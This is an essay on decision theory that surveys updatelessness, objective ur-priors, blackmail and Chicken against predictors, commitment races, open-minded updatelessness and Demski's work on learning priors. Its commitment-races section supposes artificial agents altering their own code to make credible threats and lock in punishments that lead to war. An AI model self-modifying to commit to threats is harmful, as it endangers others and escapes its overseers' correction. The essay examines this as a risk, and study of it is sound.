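Each oupᵢ is a candidate for the objective ur-prior, the one set of credences that every agent ought to have without evidence. cr(oupᵢ) is the agent's present credence that oupᵢ is correct, and u is the agent's present utility function. The formula resembles the one Meacham uses for a single agent with uncertain first credences, but here the candidates are standards for every agent and the strategy covers every agent's actions.

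If two agents want the same things and agree about the ur-prior, they rank global strategies in the same way and can cooperate without meeting. They may still fail if two strategies tie for best. In Dai's example, two copies must make different choices to win $10 each, and two strategies achieve this equally well. The copies break the tie in the same way because they run the same procedure, but strangers might not.

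The formula is less helpful to selfish agents. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player's favourite global strategy has that player defect and the other cooperate. If each does its part in its own favourite, both defect. The same could happen to selfish copies that can tell themselves apart, because a global strategy may assign them different acts. Meacham's theory for a single agent would have them act alike as long as they faced the same decision problem, since its strategies assign one act to each problem. Planning for more agents therefore doesn't always make cooperation easier.

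### Agents with different priors

The four reference points differ in which agents could share them:

| Reference point | Copies with the same observations | Copies that split recently and have seen different things | Unrelated but similar agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present self | shared | not shared | not shared |
| Actual past self | shared | shared | not shared |
| Ur-prior | shared | shared if their standards have not changed | shared if it is objective or happens to match |
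| Idealised adviser | shared | shared if they choose the same one | shared if they choose the same one |

Copies that split yesterday can ask what their shared past self would have committed them to do, and that self may have known about the game. This requires each copy to treat the original's past as its own. A literal reading of "initial credences" may not allow a duplicate to do this.

Unrelated agents can at most share an ur-prior or an adviser, and even agents with identical aims can fail to coordinate if they disagree about the ur-prior. Imagine two strangers, Ann and Bob, who want only to save as many lives as possible. Each can donate to a well or to a clinic, and either project needs both donations. The well will save 100 lives if the local water is causing an illness, and the clinic will save 100 if something else is. Ann and Bob agree that there is one correct ur-prior, and that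 it gives the water theory a probability of either 0.7 or 0.3. Ann is 75% confident that 0.7 is right, and Bob is 75% confident that 0.3 is. Their average credences in the water theory are

- Ann: 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6
- Bob: 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.4

Ann calculates that the best global strategy is for both of them to fund the well, while Bob calculates that it is for both to fund the clinic. Each expects their own plan to save 60 lives on average. Each donates according to their own plan, so neither project gets its second donation and they save nobody, even though each would have expected the other's plan to save 40 lives.

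Copies that had split recently would have shared a prior, so they would have funded the same project. The case of Ann and Bob shows that an *objective* ur-prior settles whose prior to use only if the agents agree on what it is. Ann would do better to predict Bob's donation and match it than to do her part in a strategy he won't follow. But if Bob reasons the same way about her, they may swap projects. They could avoid this by following the same adviser, but Ann would prefer one who favoured the well and Bob one who favoured the clinic, so one of them would still have to give way.

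## Facing predictors and rivals who also commit

### Three cases side by side

The table below applies all four reference points to three cases: the version of Newcomb's problem that Meacham describes, in which the forecast was made before the agent was born; the transparent version, in which the agent can already see the million; and the counterfactual mugging, after the coin has landed tails.

| Reference point | Forecast before birth | Million in view | Mugging, after tails |
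|---|---|---|---|
| Present self | EDT: one box; CDT: both | both boxes | refuse |
| First self | EDT: one box; CDT: both | one box | pay |
| Ur-prior, or an adviser with no evidence | EDT: one box; CDT: depends on timing | EDT: one box; CDT: depends on timing | EDT: pay; CDT: depends on timing |
| Adviser with the agent's evidence | EDT: one box; CDT: both | both boxes | refuse |
| Adviser who knows every relevant fact | both boxes | both boxes | refuse |

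CDT and EDT agree wherever a cell gives a single verdict. The predictor is right 99% of the time, and the agent did not bind itself earlier. The first self, the ur-prior and the adviser with no evidence all describe the set-up correctly, give heads a credence of 1/2 and treat the forecast as uncertain. In the last two columns, the predictor studied the agent after its first self had formed its credences.

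"Depends on timing" refers to a difficulty Greene found in the causal version of cohesive decision theory. This version recommends taking one box only if the agent's initial credence that the prediction has not yet been made is high enough. It recommends paying in the mugging only if that credence is above about 1%.

In the first column, the present self and the first self give the same advice, which depends on whether the agent follows CDT or EDT. As a commenter on *Can you control the past?* points out, becoming Son of CDT today would not change a CDT agent's verdict, because the forecast had already been made. In the other two columns, the advice depends mainly on whether the perspective includes what the agent has seen.

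Meacham concludes from cases like these that, under the Binding Principle, the argument from wealth counts against CDT but not EDT. The principle excuses EDT for taking both transparent boxes, because an EDT agent that could bind itself would have done so before looking. It does not excuse CDT in the first column, because nobody can bind herself before she is born. This result is surprising because causal decision theorists introduced the principle to defend standard decision theory.

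### Blackmail

Unlike the predictors in these cases, which follow a fixed rule, a blackmailer wants something from the agent and can choose her victims.

Suppose a blackmailer demands $100 and will otherwise do $1,000 worth of damage. Once the threat has arrived, paying saves $900, so an agent that judges by its present credences pays, whether it follows CDT or EDT. But a blackmailer who predicts well and wants only money will not threaten people who would refuse. The researcher with the computer virus in Soares and Fallenstein's case was this kind of blackmailer.

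Others may be stubborn: they threaten everyone and carry out the threat against anyone who refuses. Let r be their share of all the blackmailers the agent might meet, according to its prior. If the rest predict perfectly, the two policies have these expected costs:

- Pay: $100, because every blackmailer makes the threat
- Refuse: $1,000r, because only the stubborn ones do

Refusing is the better policy if r, the share of blackmailers who are stubborn, is below 10%. If the strategic blackmailers misjudge one victim in a hundred, the threshold falls to about 9%. If they misjudge more than one in eleven, the agent should pay even if no blackmailer is stubborn.

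When blackmailers are perfect predictors, only stubborn ones threaten a refuser. A refuser that receives a threat therefore knows that refusing will cost it $900 and deter nobody. Its policy benefits the possible selves who met a strategic blackmailer and were never threatened. The counterfactual mugging has the same structure, but a smaller loss.

The agent also needs a way to set r, the same difficulty that Schwarz's Newcomb's Revenge raised. If the refuser used its present credences, r would be 1 as soon as it received a threat.

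Soares and Fallenstein describe another kind of blackmail that works only on EDT agents. An agent that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who predicts the agent perfectly, finds out whether the scandal has happened. If there is no scandal and she predicts that the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and she predicts that it will refuse, she sends it a letter asking for $100 million. She explains all this in the letter but does not reveal whether there is a scandal.

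An EDT agent that has read the letter reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, whereas if it refuses, there is one and it loses $150 million. So it pays. A CDT agent refuses, because paying cannot affect whether there was a scandal. From a perspective before the letter, the expected losses are:

- Pay: 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million
- Refuse: 0.004 × 150 = $0.6 million

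An EDT agent would therefore bind itself to refusing if it could do so before the letter came. The scandal is equally likely under both policies, and the only effect of being a payer is to receive the letter 99.6% of the time. In this case, an agent that chooses from the earlier perspective has nothing to regret later, because a refuser that gets the letter learns that the scandal has already happened, and sending $100 million would not undo it.

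### Chicken against a predictor

A blackmailer may have committed herself to threatening even people who won't pay, hoping that her victims would see this and give in. For a similar reason, her victims may have committed themselves to refusing.

The game of Chicken is the standard model of such a contest. Two drivers head straight for each other, and each can dare (keep going) or swerve. The 2023 post *Open-minded updatelessness* considers a version in which one driver, the predictor, perfectly predicts the other, the agent. The predictor moves first, choosing whatever is best for her given the agent's policy. The agent sees her move and then makes its own.

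For illustration, suppose that the agent gets 3 if it dares and she swerves, 1 if it swerves and she dares, and −10 if they crash. If both swerve, it gets 2. Her payoffs mirror the agent's. The agent has four policies:

| If she swerves | If she dares | Strategic predictor's move | Agent gets from her | Agent gets from a predictor who always dares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dare | dare | swerve | 3 | −10 |
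| dare | swerve | dare | 1 | 1 |
| swerve | dare | swerve | 2 | −10 |
| swerve | swerve | dare | 1 | 1 |

If a strategic predictor foresees that the agent will dare whatever she does, she swerves, because swerving gets her 1 and daring leads to a crash, which gets her −10. If she foresees that the agent will swerve if she dares, she dares and gets 3.

The last column covers predictors who dare whatever they predict. The post calls this type "crazy", though its authors add in a comment that such a driver might simply have unusual preferences, or have made a rational commitment based on some principle of fairness. If s is their share in the agent's prior, always daring is worth

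3(1 − s) − 10s = 3 − 13s

Giving way to a dare is worth 1 against either type. Always daring is therefore better only if 3 − 13s > 1, which means that s must be below 2/13, or about 15%. At s = 5% it is worth 2.35, and at s = 20% only 0.4. (The policy in the third row is never best, because always daring does as well against the stubborn type and better against the strategic one.)

Suppose s is 5% and the agent sees her dare. It now knows that she is stubborn and that swerving would be worth 11 more than crashing. Its present self would swerve, so a strategic predictor would dare against an agent that uses its present self as its reference point. The updateless agent keeps going and crashes.

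### When both sides are updateless

The agent in that example faces someone who responds to its policy. A reader of the post remarked that a "crazy" opponent is interchangeable with a normal one who committed first. Two updateless agents can each be the stubborn opponent that the other thought unlikely.

Suppose each driver has only a rough idea of how the other thinks. Each thinks there is a 5% chance that the other will dare no matter what, and otherwise expects the other to foresee its policy and give way. Each calculates that always daring is worth 2.35 and giving way is worth 1, so both dare and get −10.

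Neither driver miscalculated, and both priors may have been reasonable. If one driver had put the chance of a stubborn opponent at 1/6, it would have swerved and the other would have received 3. The driver with the more accurate view of its opponent would then have received the smaller payoff. Two drivers that knew they were copies of each other could avoid the crash by treating their moves as linked and both swerving, for 2 each, but strangers with similar priors may have no reason to think this way.

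A LessWrong reader doubted that updateless agents could race to commit, arguing that an agent calculating its policy is only discovering what its decision was always going to be, so neither agent decides first. Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on logical updatelessness, accepted that there is already a fact about what each program will do. But neither agent knows this fact while it is still thinking, and each may believe that its conclusion affects the other's. An agent that stops thinking early can then be "first" in the sense that matters, but it will have thought less about what it is committing to.

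### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019) writes in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that agents that care only about consequences can want to make commitments as soon as possible, and that commitments made too soon can be disastrous. Kokotajlo calls these agents "consequentialists" in the narrow sense that they ignore history, including whether someone else's malice produced their present options.

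Such agents threaten anyone who might give in, if they don't expect retaliation, and they give in to credible threats unless they fear that doing so would hurt their reputation. Whoever commits first can therefore largely control what the other does. In the game of Chicken, the first driver to throw her steering wheel out of the window wins. If both drivers throw out their wheels before either sees the other do it, they crash.

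An agent commits "first" if it does so before learning what the other agent has committed to, regardless of the date. A commitment made next year can come first if its maker has refused to find out what the other side has done. Becoming updateless is like making a great many commitments at once, so these agents have an incentive to do it early. They must decide how long to think about game theory beforehand, and that thinking may reveal what the other side has committed to.

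Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents who could foresee the crash would commit much sooner than would otherwise be best, because they would weigh the benefits of further thought against the danger of being second. This is a reply to the objection that such agents would choose better commitments. Each agent gains from committing before it has learned very much, even though they would all gain if they all learned more first.

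Well-intentioned agents can still make commitments that lead to conflict. In an example from *The Commitment Races problem*, two artificial agents think briefly about bullying and then alter themselves to punish it severely, but they define bullying slightly differently. One objects to any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into a war.

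The disagreement can be large even in a simple case. Suppose two farmers must divide 100 acres, and the first can use at most 50 while the second can use all 100. The Nash solution gives each farmer 50 acres. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each farmer two-thirds of the most they could use, which is 33⅓ acres for the first and 66⅔ for the second. If each insists on the solution that favours them, they demand 116⅔ acres in total. Both solutions are respectable accounts of fairness, so each farmer sees the other as the aggressor.

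Kokotajlo argues that people are bad at committing themselves, whereas an artificial agent could alter its own code and might find it easier to make its threats credible. The rarity of threats and destructive fights among people today therefore may not mean that the danger is small. He had resolved to be updateless from the moment he learned of the idea, and was later glad that he could not actually commit to anything then. He thinks the stakes justify much more thought about how to avoid disaster, though he does not claim that disaster is likely.

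### What it costs to ignore information

Soto argued in 2024 that this difficulty reflects a trade-off that no version of updatelessness can remove. An agent that lets its action depend on a piece of information can respond well to it, but also gives power to anyone who can affect that information. In the game of chicken, for example, a driver who swerves whenever the other driver goes straight will never crash into a stubborn opponent, but every strategic opponent will go straight and win.

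With the Chicken payoffs, an agent that lets the other player's dare affect its move gains 11 against a stubborn opponent and loses 2 against a strategic one. If s is the probability that the opponent is stubborn, responding to the dare is better when 11s > 2(1 − s), which again means s must be above 2/13.

There is no conflict if the agent can foresee exactly how each fact will matter. Suppose a distant digit of pi is useful only for answering a question in a television quiz, and knowing it is dangerous only in the version of the counterfactual mugging that uses that digit. The agent can adopt a policy of giving the right answer in the quiz and ignoring the digit when it meets the mugger. Soto argues that agents usually don't know in advance which situations they will face or which facts will help them there.

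He also argues that an agent can't learn everything first and decide afterwards what to use. If that decision depends on what it has learned, others can exploit the dependence, and if it doesn't, the agent is being updateless.

Yudkowsky objected in the comments to Soto's picture of updateless agents that are "scared" to learn. As he understands it, an updateless agent never needs to remain ignorant, because it responds to what it learns as its past self would have wanted. True information therefore cannot harm the agent by turning it against that self. It could harm the agent only if someone punished it specifically for having learned the information, and made herself worse off by doing so.

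Soto agreed and admitted he had used a caricature. An updateless agent can look at whatever it likes, but it must decide from its prior whether its later actions will depend on what it sees. No rule can make that decision well for every prior, so agents with different priors may choose policies that clash. He shares the intuition in favour of choosing by the prior, but suspects updateless agents would do worse on average in complex environments, because many would commit based on poor beliefs.

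Yudkowsky's correction does not prevent the crash between two drivers who always dare. Soto's argument requires only that each driver chose her policy from a prior that was wrong about the other. Yudkowsky's reply would fully answer this argument only if there were some reason to expect capable agents to have compatible priors, and Soto said he had seen no convincing argument for this.

Soto also compares updateless commitment to a risky bet. If 5% of opponents are stubborn, an agent that always dares has a high expected payoff in each game, but its chance of getting through twenty games without a crash is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If a crash is fatal, more cautious agents may last longer, though they may also lose most of what they have to bullies. He leaves open which effect would be stronger.

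### Giving in only some of the time

Yudkowsky is sceptical about commitment races more generally. He thinks they occur only between agents that behave foolishly when faced with someone who appears committed. Suppose he and a rival have $10 to divide, and she will leave them both with nothing unless he offers her at least $6. He considers $5 fair, so he would offer $6 with a probability slightly below 5/6, which brings her slightly less than 5/6 × $6 = $5 on average. She would have done better by asking for half, and she cannot change this by committing before he does.

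His way of responding leaves him with about $3.33 on average, compared with $4 if he gave in every time. He would lose much more by refusing outright.

The same idea improves the agent's options in Chicken. If the agent responds to a dare by swerving with probability p and otherwise keeps going, a strategic predictor expects 3p − 10(1 − p) = 13p − 10 from daring and 1 from swerving. She swerves as long as p is below 11/13, or about 85%, so the agent can deter her while giving way to most of the dares it sees. With p just below 11/13, the agent expects about −0.7 against a stubborn predictor, compared with −10 from always daring. This policy beats giving way every time as long as fewer than 13 in 24 opponents are stubborn. The 2/13 threshold therefore applies only to agents that cannot randomize.

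If two agents like this each believed that the other had committed to daring, each would keep going with a probability of about 2/13. They would crash about 2.4% of the time, while two agents that always dare would crash every time. But the policy requires a random device whose result the other side cannot predict.

An agent that responds in this way is not a consequentialist in Kokotajlo's sense, since it sometimes accepts a crash it could have avoided rather than reward a demand it considers unfair. That may be a good reason not to be such a consequentialist. Wei Dai was less confident that a solution exists. He said he had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and did not know how to turn Yudkowsky's reasoning about one game into a general theory. He thought agents might simply race as cleverly as they could, or mix racing with trade. Yudkowsky agreed there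 was a basic difficulty he could not resolve, and said he had been describing properties that a solution would need.

Another participant pointed out that partial refusal deters only a rival who adjusts her demands to it. A rival might commit to ignoring such refusals by the same reasoning that leads the victim to refuse unfair offers. The method also starts from a view about what is fair. If the two farmers disagree about that, each could refuse part of the time, believing this was justified, and regard the other's refusals as unprovoked. They would waste less land than in an all-out war, but they would still waste some.

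### Whether an earlier or better perspective eases the race

An agent that commits from its present perspective has the strongest reason to hurry. Once it learns that its rival is committed to daring, it will expect daring to be disastrous and will prefer to swerve. It must therefore bind itself before it learns this, and the longer it thinks first, the more it risks finding out too soon.

Using the actual past self as the reference point removes the need to hurry. The agent will do what its first self would have bound it to do, whether it works this out today or in ten years, so it loses nothing by learning more in the meantime. However, the commitments it honours depend on the judgment of a first self that knew less and may have had hardly any idea how many people are stubborn. Two agents whose first selves were both optimistic about this will still crash, as they could have by racing to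 commit, however much they have since learned about each other.

The ur-prior is an even earlier reference point, and it leaves out everything anyone has observed about how people respond to threats. If there is one objective ur-prior and both sides know it, neither will be surprised by the other's beliefs. But agreeing on beliefs doesn't settle which side should swerve when each wants the other to.

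An ur-prior also doesn't remove the problem of how long to think. In a comment on *Open-minded updatelessness*, Kokotajlo argued that acting on a reconstructed prior might solve the part of the commitment race that concerns empirical evidence. But real agents also have to work out the consequences of their beliefs, and in doing so they can learn what a rival will do.

One of Soto's readers proposed that an agent ignore its observations when choosing a policy but take account of everything it has calculated. Clear thinking would then never be a disadvantage by the agent's own standard, and commitment races might end reasonably. The agent would refuse to pay after losing on a digit of pi, as it would with a standard ur-prior, but the reader accepted this because such muggings seem rare. Soto replied that other agents may not follow the same rule. An agent that expected its rivals to update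 on their calculations would have a reason to commit before doing its own, because the rivals could then work out that it had committed and give way.

An adviser could do more than any of these if both sides followed his advice. In Chicken he could toss a coin and tell one driver to dare and the other to swerve. This would give each driver 2 on average and rule out a crash. But the drivers have to identify the same adviser without agreeing on one beforehand. An adviser who knows about the rival's commitment will tell an agent to give way, while one who knows nothing about the rival may tell it to dare. Even two equally well-informed advisers might disagree about fairness, one favouring Nash's solution and the other Kalai and Smorodinsky's. Each farmer would rather follow the adviser who gives them more land, and whoever commits to an adviser first leaves the other to accept that adviser or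 fight.

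## When the prior turns out to be incomplete or wrong

The drivers in the last section underestimated how many opponents are stubborn. A prior can also leave out a possibility entirely, as an infant's credences leave out predictors who pay people for what they would have done on tails. Updateless agents have particular trouble with both defects because they keep judging their policies by the prior they started with.

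### Learning and awareness growth

An agent that learns a coin landed tails can update because its prior already gave probabilities to heads and tails. In awareness growth, an agent comes to conceive of a possibility it had not considered. Someone who discovers a rule halfway through a board game may have had no credence about that rule, in which case they cannot condition on it.

An agent can prepare for this by giving some credence to a catch-all hypothesis, such as "something I haven't thought of". Many philosophers think catch-alls are defective and that Bayesian theory therefore needs amending. Chloé de Canson argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that the orthodox theory handles growing awareness well, because a person whose awareness grows is learning to draw finer distinctions. On this view, a driver who had only thought "she might dare" could later divide that into "she might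 dare because she expects me to swerve" and "she might dare whatever I do".

Even then, the driver needs probabilities for the new possibilities. A popular rule called reverse Bayesianism keeps the ratios between the old probabilities fixed, but it does not determine the probabilities of the new possibilities. If a driver thought a strategic opponent twice as likely as a timid one and then assigns a probability of 0.3 to stubborn opponents, the other two get about 0.47 and 0.23. *Open-minded updatelessness* cites philosophers who reject the rule as a general norm, because a new idea can be evidence about the old possibilities.

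### Closed and open minds

Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and Sylvester Kollin, who wrote that post, distinguish two ways for an updateless agent to respond when its awareness grows. A closed-minded agent ignores the new possibility and keeps to its plan. This makes it consistent over time, but it may be wrong every time. Sometimes it will not know what to do, for instance if the newly discovered rule forbids the move it had planned.

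An open-minded agent works out what prior it *should* have had at the outset, given everything it can now conceive of but not what it has observed. It then follows the policy that is best by that prior among those that fit what it has already done. Its reference point therefore combines the evidence it had at the beginning with the ideas it has now. In the comments, one of the three agrees that this fits Meacham's theory well if we take the ur-prior to be the one the agent should have had with greater awareness.

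In the game of Chicken from the previous section, the agent gets 3 if it dares and the predictor swerves, 1 if it swerves and the predictor dares, and −10 if they crash. Suppose the agent has never thought of stubborn predictors, who dare whatever they foresee. It expects every predictor to swerve in response to a policy of always daring, so it adopts that policy. Then it sees the predictor dare. It realises that stubborn predictors are possible and asks what prior probability it should have given them.

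| Prior for stubborn predictors | Always dare | Swerve if she dares | Open-minded agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 1 | dares |
| 0.3 | −0.9 | 1 | swerves |
| 0.5 | −3.5 | 1 | swerves |

An agent that updated on her dare would swerve in all three rows. At 0.1, the open-minded agent keeps going and crashes, even though it now understands what kind of driver it is facing.

### When rivals can change what an agent thinks of

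At 0.3 the agent swerves, and an ordinary strategic predictor can take advantage of this. She foresees that if she dares, the agent will think of stubborn predictors, revise its prior and give way. So she dares, and the agent gets 1 from her instead of the 3 it would have got by being closed-minded. Macé, Clifton and Kollin call an agent exploitable if an adversary can gain in this way by making it aware of something. They define two versions of open-mindedness:

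- An *ex-ante optimal* agent always follows the policy that is best by its revised prior.
- An *unexploitable* agent does the same unless the revision would let an adversary exploit it, in which case it keeps its old policy.

Neither version has both advantages in this game. Of the two policies, only always daring deters the strategic predictor, but by the revised prior it is worth −0.9, while swerving is worth 1. Macé, Clifton and Kollin prefer the optimal version, since an agent that accepts its new prior has no reason to choose a policy it now considers worse just to avoid being exploited in some cases.

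The conflict is less common if the agent can randomise. As the last section showed, a strategic predictor swerves if the agent gives way to dares with a probability just below 11/13. At a prior of 0.3 for stubborn predictors, this policy is worth about 1.89, more than either alternative, and the agent still gets 3 against the strategic predictor. The agent must choose between optimality and protection from exploitation only when the prior for stubborn predictors is above 13/24, or about 54%.

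Kokotajlo raised a broader objection in the comments on *Open-minded updatelessness*. If agents revise their priors whenever they see something they hadn't thought of, their rivals have a reason to commit to outlandish strategies and then reveal them. This would restart the commitment race, with each side trying to influence what the other thinks of. A co-author replied that the agent would have wanted to swerve anyway if it had known about stubborn predictors from the start, so rivals can only make it aware of things it would have wanted to consider in advance. Kokotajlo answered that the same argument could excuse ordinary exploitation, since people who give in to threats would also have planned to give in if they had known the threats were coming.

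Macé, Clifton and Kollin's reply depends on where the 0.3 comes from. Suppose the agent would have settled on 0.1 if someone had merely described stubborn predictors to it, but settles on 0.3 because it has just seen a driver dare. The observation has then affected its prior, and a strategic predictor can exploit that. To prevent this, the agent needs principles for setting priors that don't depend on how it came across an idea. They leave those principles open but mention dividing credence equally among the hypotheses, which would give 0.5 here, and reasoning about how often evolution would produce such drivers.

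### One coin, many payments

An agent can conceive of every relevant possibility and still have a bad prior. Demski (*In defense of open-minded UDT*, 2024) argues that UDT can stop such an agent from ever correcting its mistake.

He begins with a version of the counterfactual mugging in which the predictor returns every week but tosses the coin only once. It landed tails, so she asks for $100 each week. Had it landed heads, she would have paid the agent $10,000 for every week in which she predicted that it would pay on tails. If every dollar is worth the same, each weekly payment adds $4,950 to the policy's expected value under the prior, so UDT recommends paying forever. After a hundred weeks, the agent has paid $10,000 for the sake of the heads outcome, which it has known for nearly two years did not happen.

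Demski expects many readers to feel increasingly foolish about paying as the weeks go by, and more so if the mugger uses a digit of pi. Some of his readers did not feel this way, and one pointed out that the case is much like a single mugging in which the agent agrees to a recurring payment. That seems right, because if one payment is reasonable, so are a hundred, unless the agent has less and less money to spare. Demski conceded that the example persuades mainly those who already share his doubts.

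### Lizard World

In his second, more troubling case, an agent's prior assigns probability 1/2 to ending up in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake and richly reward anyone whose policy matches an updating agent's. The agent in fact lives on Earth, has abundant evidence of this, and meets Nesov's predictor.

Let ℓ be the prior probability of Lizard World and L the lizards' reward. If the agent is sure to meet the mugger on Earth, a policy of paying her is worth 4,950(1 − ℓ) and refusing is worth ℓL. The agent therefore refuses if the reward is more than $4,950 when ℓ = 1/2, or more than about $4.95 billion when ℓ is one in a million. These thresholds stay the same however much evidence the agent gathers that there are no lizards.

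No-mega, the predictor who rewards people for refusing Nesov's game, posed a similar problem. Demski uses the lizards to question what it means for UDT to "solve" the counterfactual mugging. Real agents start with a broad prior rather than one that matches the problem, because they need a broad prior to learn what world they are in. They then gather evidence that they are facing a mugging. UDT recommends paying only if nothing else in that prior outweighs the $4,950. A broad prior will contain many strange worlds, and some of them may offer rewards for what the agent does on Earth.

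One reader objected that this problem is not unique to UDT. An ordinary Bayesian might believe in a god who rewards people after death for not eating apples, and so never eat one. Demski agreed that this is a problem but thought UDT's was worse. An updating agent can lower its credence in the god as evidence comes in, but for a UDT agent only the lizards' prior probability matters. A preference for simple hypotheses may not help, since Lizard World need not be very complicated.

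Another reader suggested that for every world that rewards a policy there may be another that punishes it, so that the two cancel out. They would have to cancel very precisely. If the lizards have a prior probability of one in a million and offer a trillion dollars, they add $1,000,000 to the expected value of refusing. The agent then pays Nesov's predictor only if worlds with the opposite incentive add at least $995,050 to the value of paying, which is no more than half a per cent less than the lizards add to refusing. Demski doubted that everything would cancel out, but he weakened his claim and now says that with a broad prior not designed for the problem, an agent's actions will probably often depend more on such alternatives than on what it knows about its own world.

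### Two conditions for learning

Demski proposes two ways to describe an updateless agent that eventually learns. P₀ is the agent's prior, and Pₙ is that prior updated on everything the agent has observed up to step n.

- *Learning-UDT*: for every n there is a time tₙ after which all the agent's decisions maximise expected utility according to Pₙ.
- *Eventual Learning*: at each time t the agent follows UDT with the prior P_f(t), where f(t) grows without limit.

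The first condition also applies to P₀, so an agent that meets it must eventually satisfy its original prior and all its updated ones at once. This is possible only if these priors come to recommend the same decisions, which rules out an original prior that gives the lizards too much influence. The second condition doesn't limit the prior in this way, but it requires the agent to eventually update on each observation.

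Suppose an agent updates on everything after a delay of 52 weeks. If the predictor asks about the same coin every week, the agent pays 52 times, $5,200 in total, and then refuses. If she tosses a new coin every week, the agent always pays, because it has never yet updated on the latest toss. It also stops acting for the lizards' sake once it has updated on the evidence that it lives on Earth.

The delay is arbitrary, so even an agent that updates at once, f(t) = t, satisfies Eventual Learning, although it never pays. Demski has slower learning in mind, and he doesn't endorse Eventual Learning as a requirement of rationality. He leaves open whether any broad prior would let a UDT agent satisfy the first condition and also handle counterfactual muggings well.

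### The incentive to bind returns

Demski's imagined interlocutor objects that updating late still leaves an agent inconsistent over time. Judged by the agent's prior, stopping after 52 weeks instead of paying for ten years forgoes 468 payments worth $4,950 each, or about $2.3 million. If the agent could bind itself at the start, it would commit to keep paying. UDT appealed to many people because it seemed to make such binding unnecessary.

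He gives two replies. First, in 2024 he knew of no "tiling theorem" for UDT, meaning a proof that a UDT agent would never want to change how it makes decisions, so nobody had shown that UDT itself was free of the problem. Second, he thinks an agent with a broad prior starts out so ignorant that it would probably modify itself unwisely, which would make its wish to bind its later selves a poor guide to how they should act.

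Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) have since sketched such a theorem in *Understanding Trust*. They assume that problems are "fair", meaning that an agent's payoff depends only on how it behaves, not on how it reaches its decisions. For any policy that involves self-modification, another policy then produces the same outward behaviour without it. Both policies have the same value, so a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues do not find this very satisfying, because the agent chooses its whole policy in one calculation and never has to trust a later self whose choices it cannot foresee.

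The theorem weakens Demski's first reply but not his second. The expected values in the proof all come from the agent's own fixed prior. The theorem also applies to an agent that refuses to pay on Earth because of the lizards, since the problem is fair if the lizards reward behaviour. Part of what is wrong with this agent is that it has no wish to change.

Macé, Clifton and Kollin discuss why open-minded agents might be tempted to bind themselves to being closed-minded. They think this would appeal to such an agent only if at least one of three things is true: open-mindedness takes more computation, the agent expects to acquire beliefs or preferences it doesn't now endorse, or others respond differently to closed-minded agents. The third is likely in a commitment race, because a rival may find a fixed policy easier to predict.

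### The correct prior or one's own

Demski still needs to explain why an agent should ever revise the prior it uses to judge policies. His interlocutor holds that an agent can trust only its own prior, but Demski answers that people often trust beliefs they don't yet have. For example, Alice can think that Bob's credences are more accurate than hers, or that her own will be more accurate next year, as long as she doesn't know in detail what those credences are.

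He then asks the interlocutor which prior we should give a machine that follows UDT with human values, assuming we know exactly what those values are and can build the machine. The interlocutor says it should have ours. A broader prior would make the machine sacrifice things we care about for worlds we don't believe in, and a better-informed one might make it refuse muggings we would want it to accept.

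Nobody can write down the human prior. Suppose we have narrowed it to two candidates, and acting on the wrong one, or even on an equal mixture of both, would be disastrous by the standards of the right one. We would want the machine to find out which is right and use it. It should therefore update on evidence about which prior to have, even if it is updateless about everything else.

Demski argues that we are in the same position as the machine, because we are still working out what our prior should be. He prefers to call this a search for the *correct* prior, since we are uncertain about which beliefs to endorse, not just which ones we have. Judging whether a prior is correct in this sense requires a standard other than accuracy. Once the coin has landed tails, the most accurate credence in heads is 0, yet UDT's defenders think 1/2 is the right credence to use.

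In the comments, Demski suggests that the standard may involve frequencies. He regards a coin as fair if it fits naturally into a sequence of tosses that come up heads about half the time, with no pattern he could exploit. This would explain why 1/2 seems right for Nesov's deterministic coin. It also fits his view that paying makes more sense for a very distant digit of pi than for an early one. But a single toss belongs to many sequences, and the agent still has to decide which one counts. If the sequence is all tosses made in exactly the same way as this one, the deterministic coin would land tails every time.

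### Bargaining between hypotheses

A reader doubted that an agent needs any special rule to learn which prior is right. In his example, one envelope contains $100, the other leads to a loss of $10,000, and a long calculation would reveal which is which. A UDT agent whose prior connects the envelopes to the calculation's result will do the calculation and open the right one, because the best policy already includes responding to what the agent learns.

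Demski replied that this works only if each hypothesis assigns value only to what happens in its own world. His later post *Geometric UDT* (2025) gives an example with values in place of priors. A machine assigns equal probability to people caring only about puppies and to people caring only about rainbows, and it will soon be able to tell which is true. Filling the world with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies.

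| Policy | Only the actual world counts | Both possible worlds count |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make whichever people value | 95 | 95 |

In the last column, people who value rainbows also care about the rainbows that the machine would have made if people had valued puppies, and likewise for puppies. The best policy is then to make rainbows whatever the machine learns, so if people actually value puppies, they get nothing they want.

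To avoid this, Demski treats the hypotheses like parties to a negotiation. The fallback is what an updating agent would do. The machine chooses the policy that maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains over the fallback, as in Nash's bargaining solution. In the last column, the fallback is to make whichever people value, which is worth 90 if they value puppies and 100 if they value rainbows. Making more rainbows means making fewer puppies, so no change benefits both hypotheses, and the machine keeps the fallback.

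One can still describe a policy chosen this way as the best one by *some* prior. Demski calls that prior "fair" and the agent's actual credences "honest". A critic replied that if both possible worlds count, the machine should make rainbows because they are easier to make. Demski accepts this if the even split represents what people actually want. He rejects it if they have definite values that the machine doesn't yet know, because always making rainbows then risks an avoidable disaster. He gives priority to protecting people whichever hypothesis is true, even when this lowers the expected value by the machine's own credences.

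This method's recommendation in the counterfactual mugging depends on how one divides the prior into hypotheses. If "heads" and "tails" are separate hypotheses and refusing is the fallback, paying leaves the agent better off under one and worse off under the other, so the agent refuses. If "the coin is fair" is a single hypothesis, paying gains the agent $4,950 on average under it, so the agent pays.

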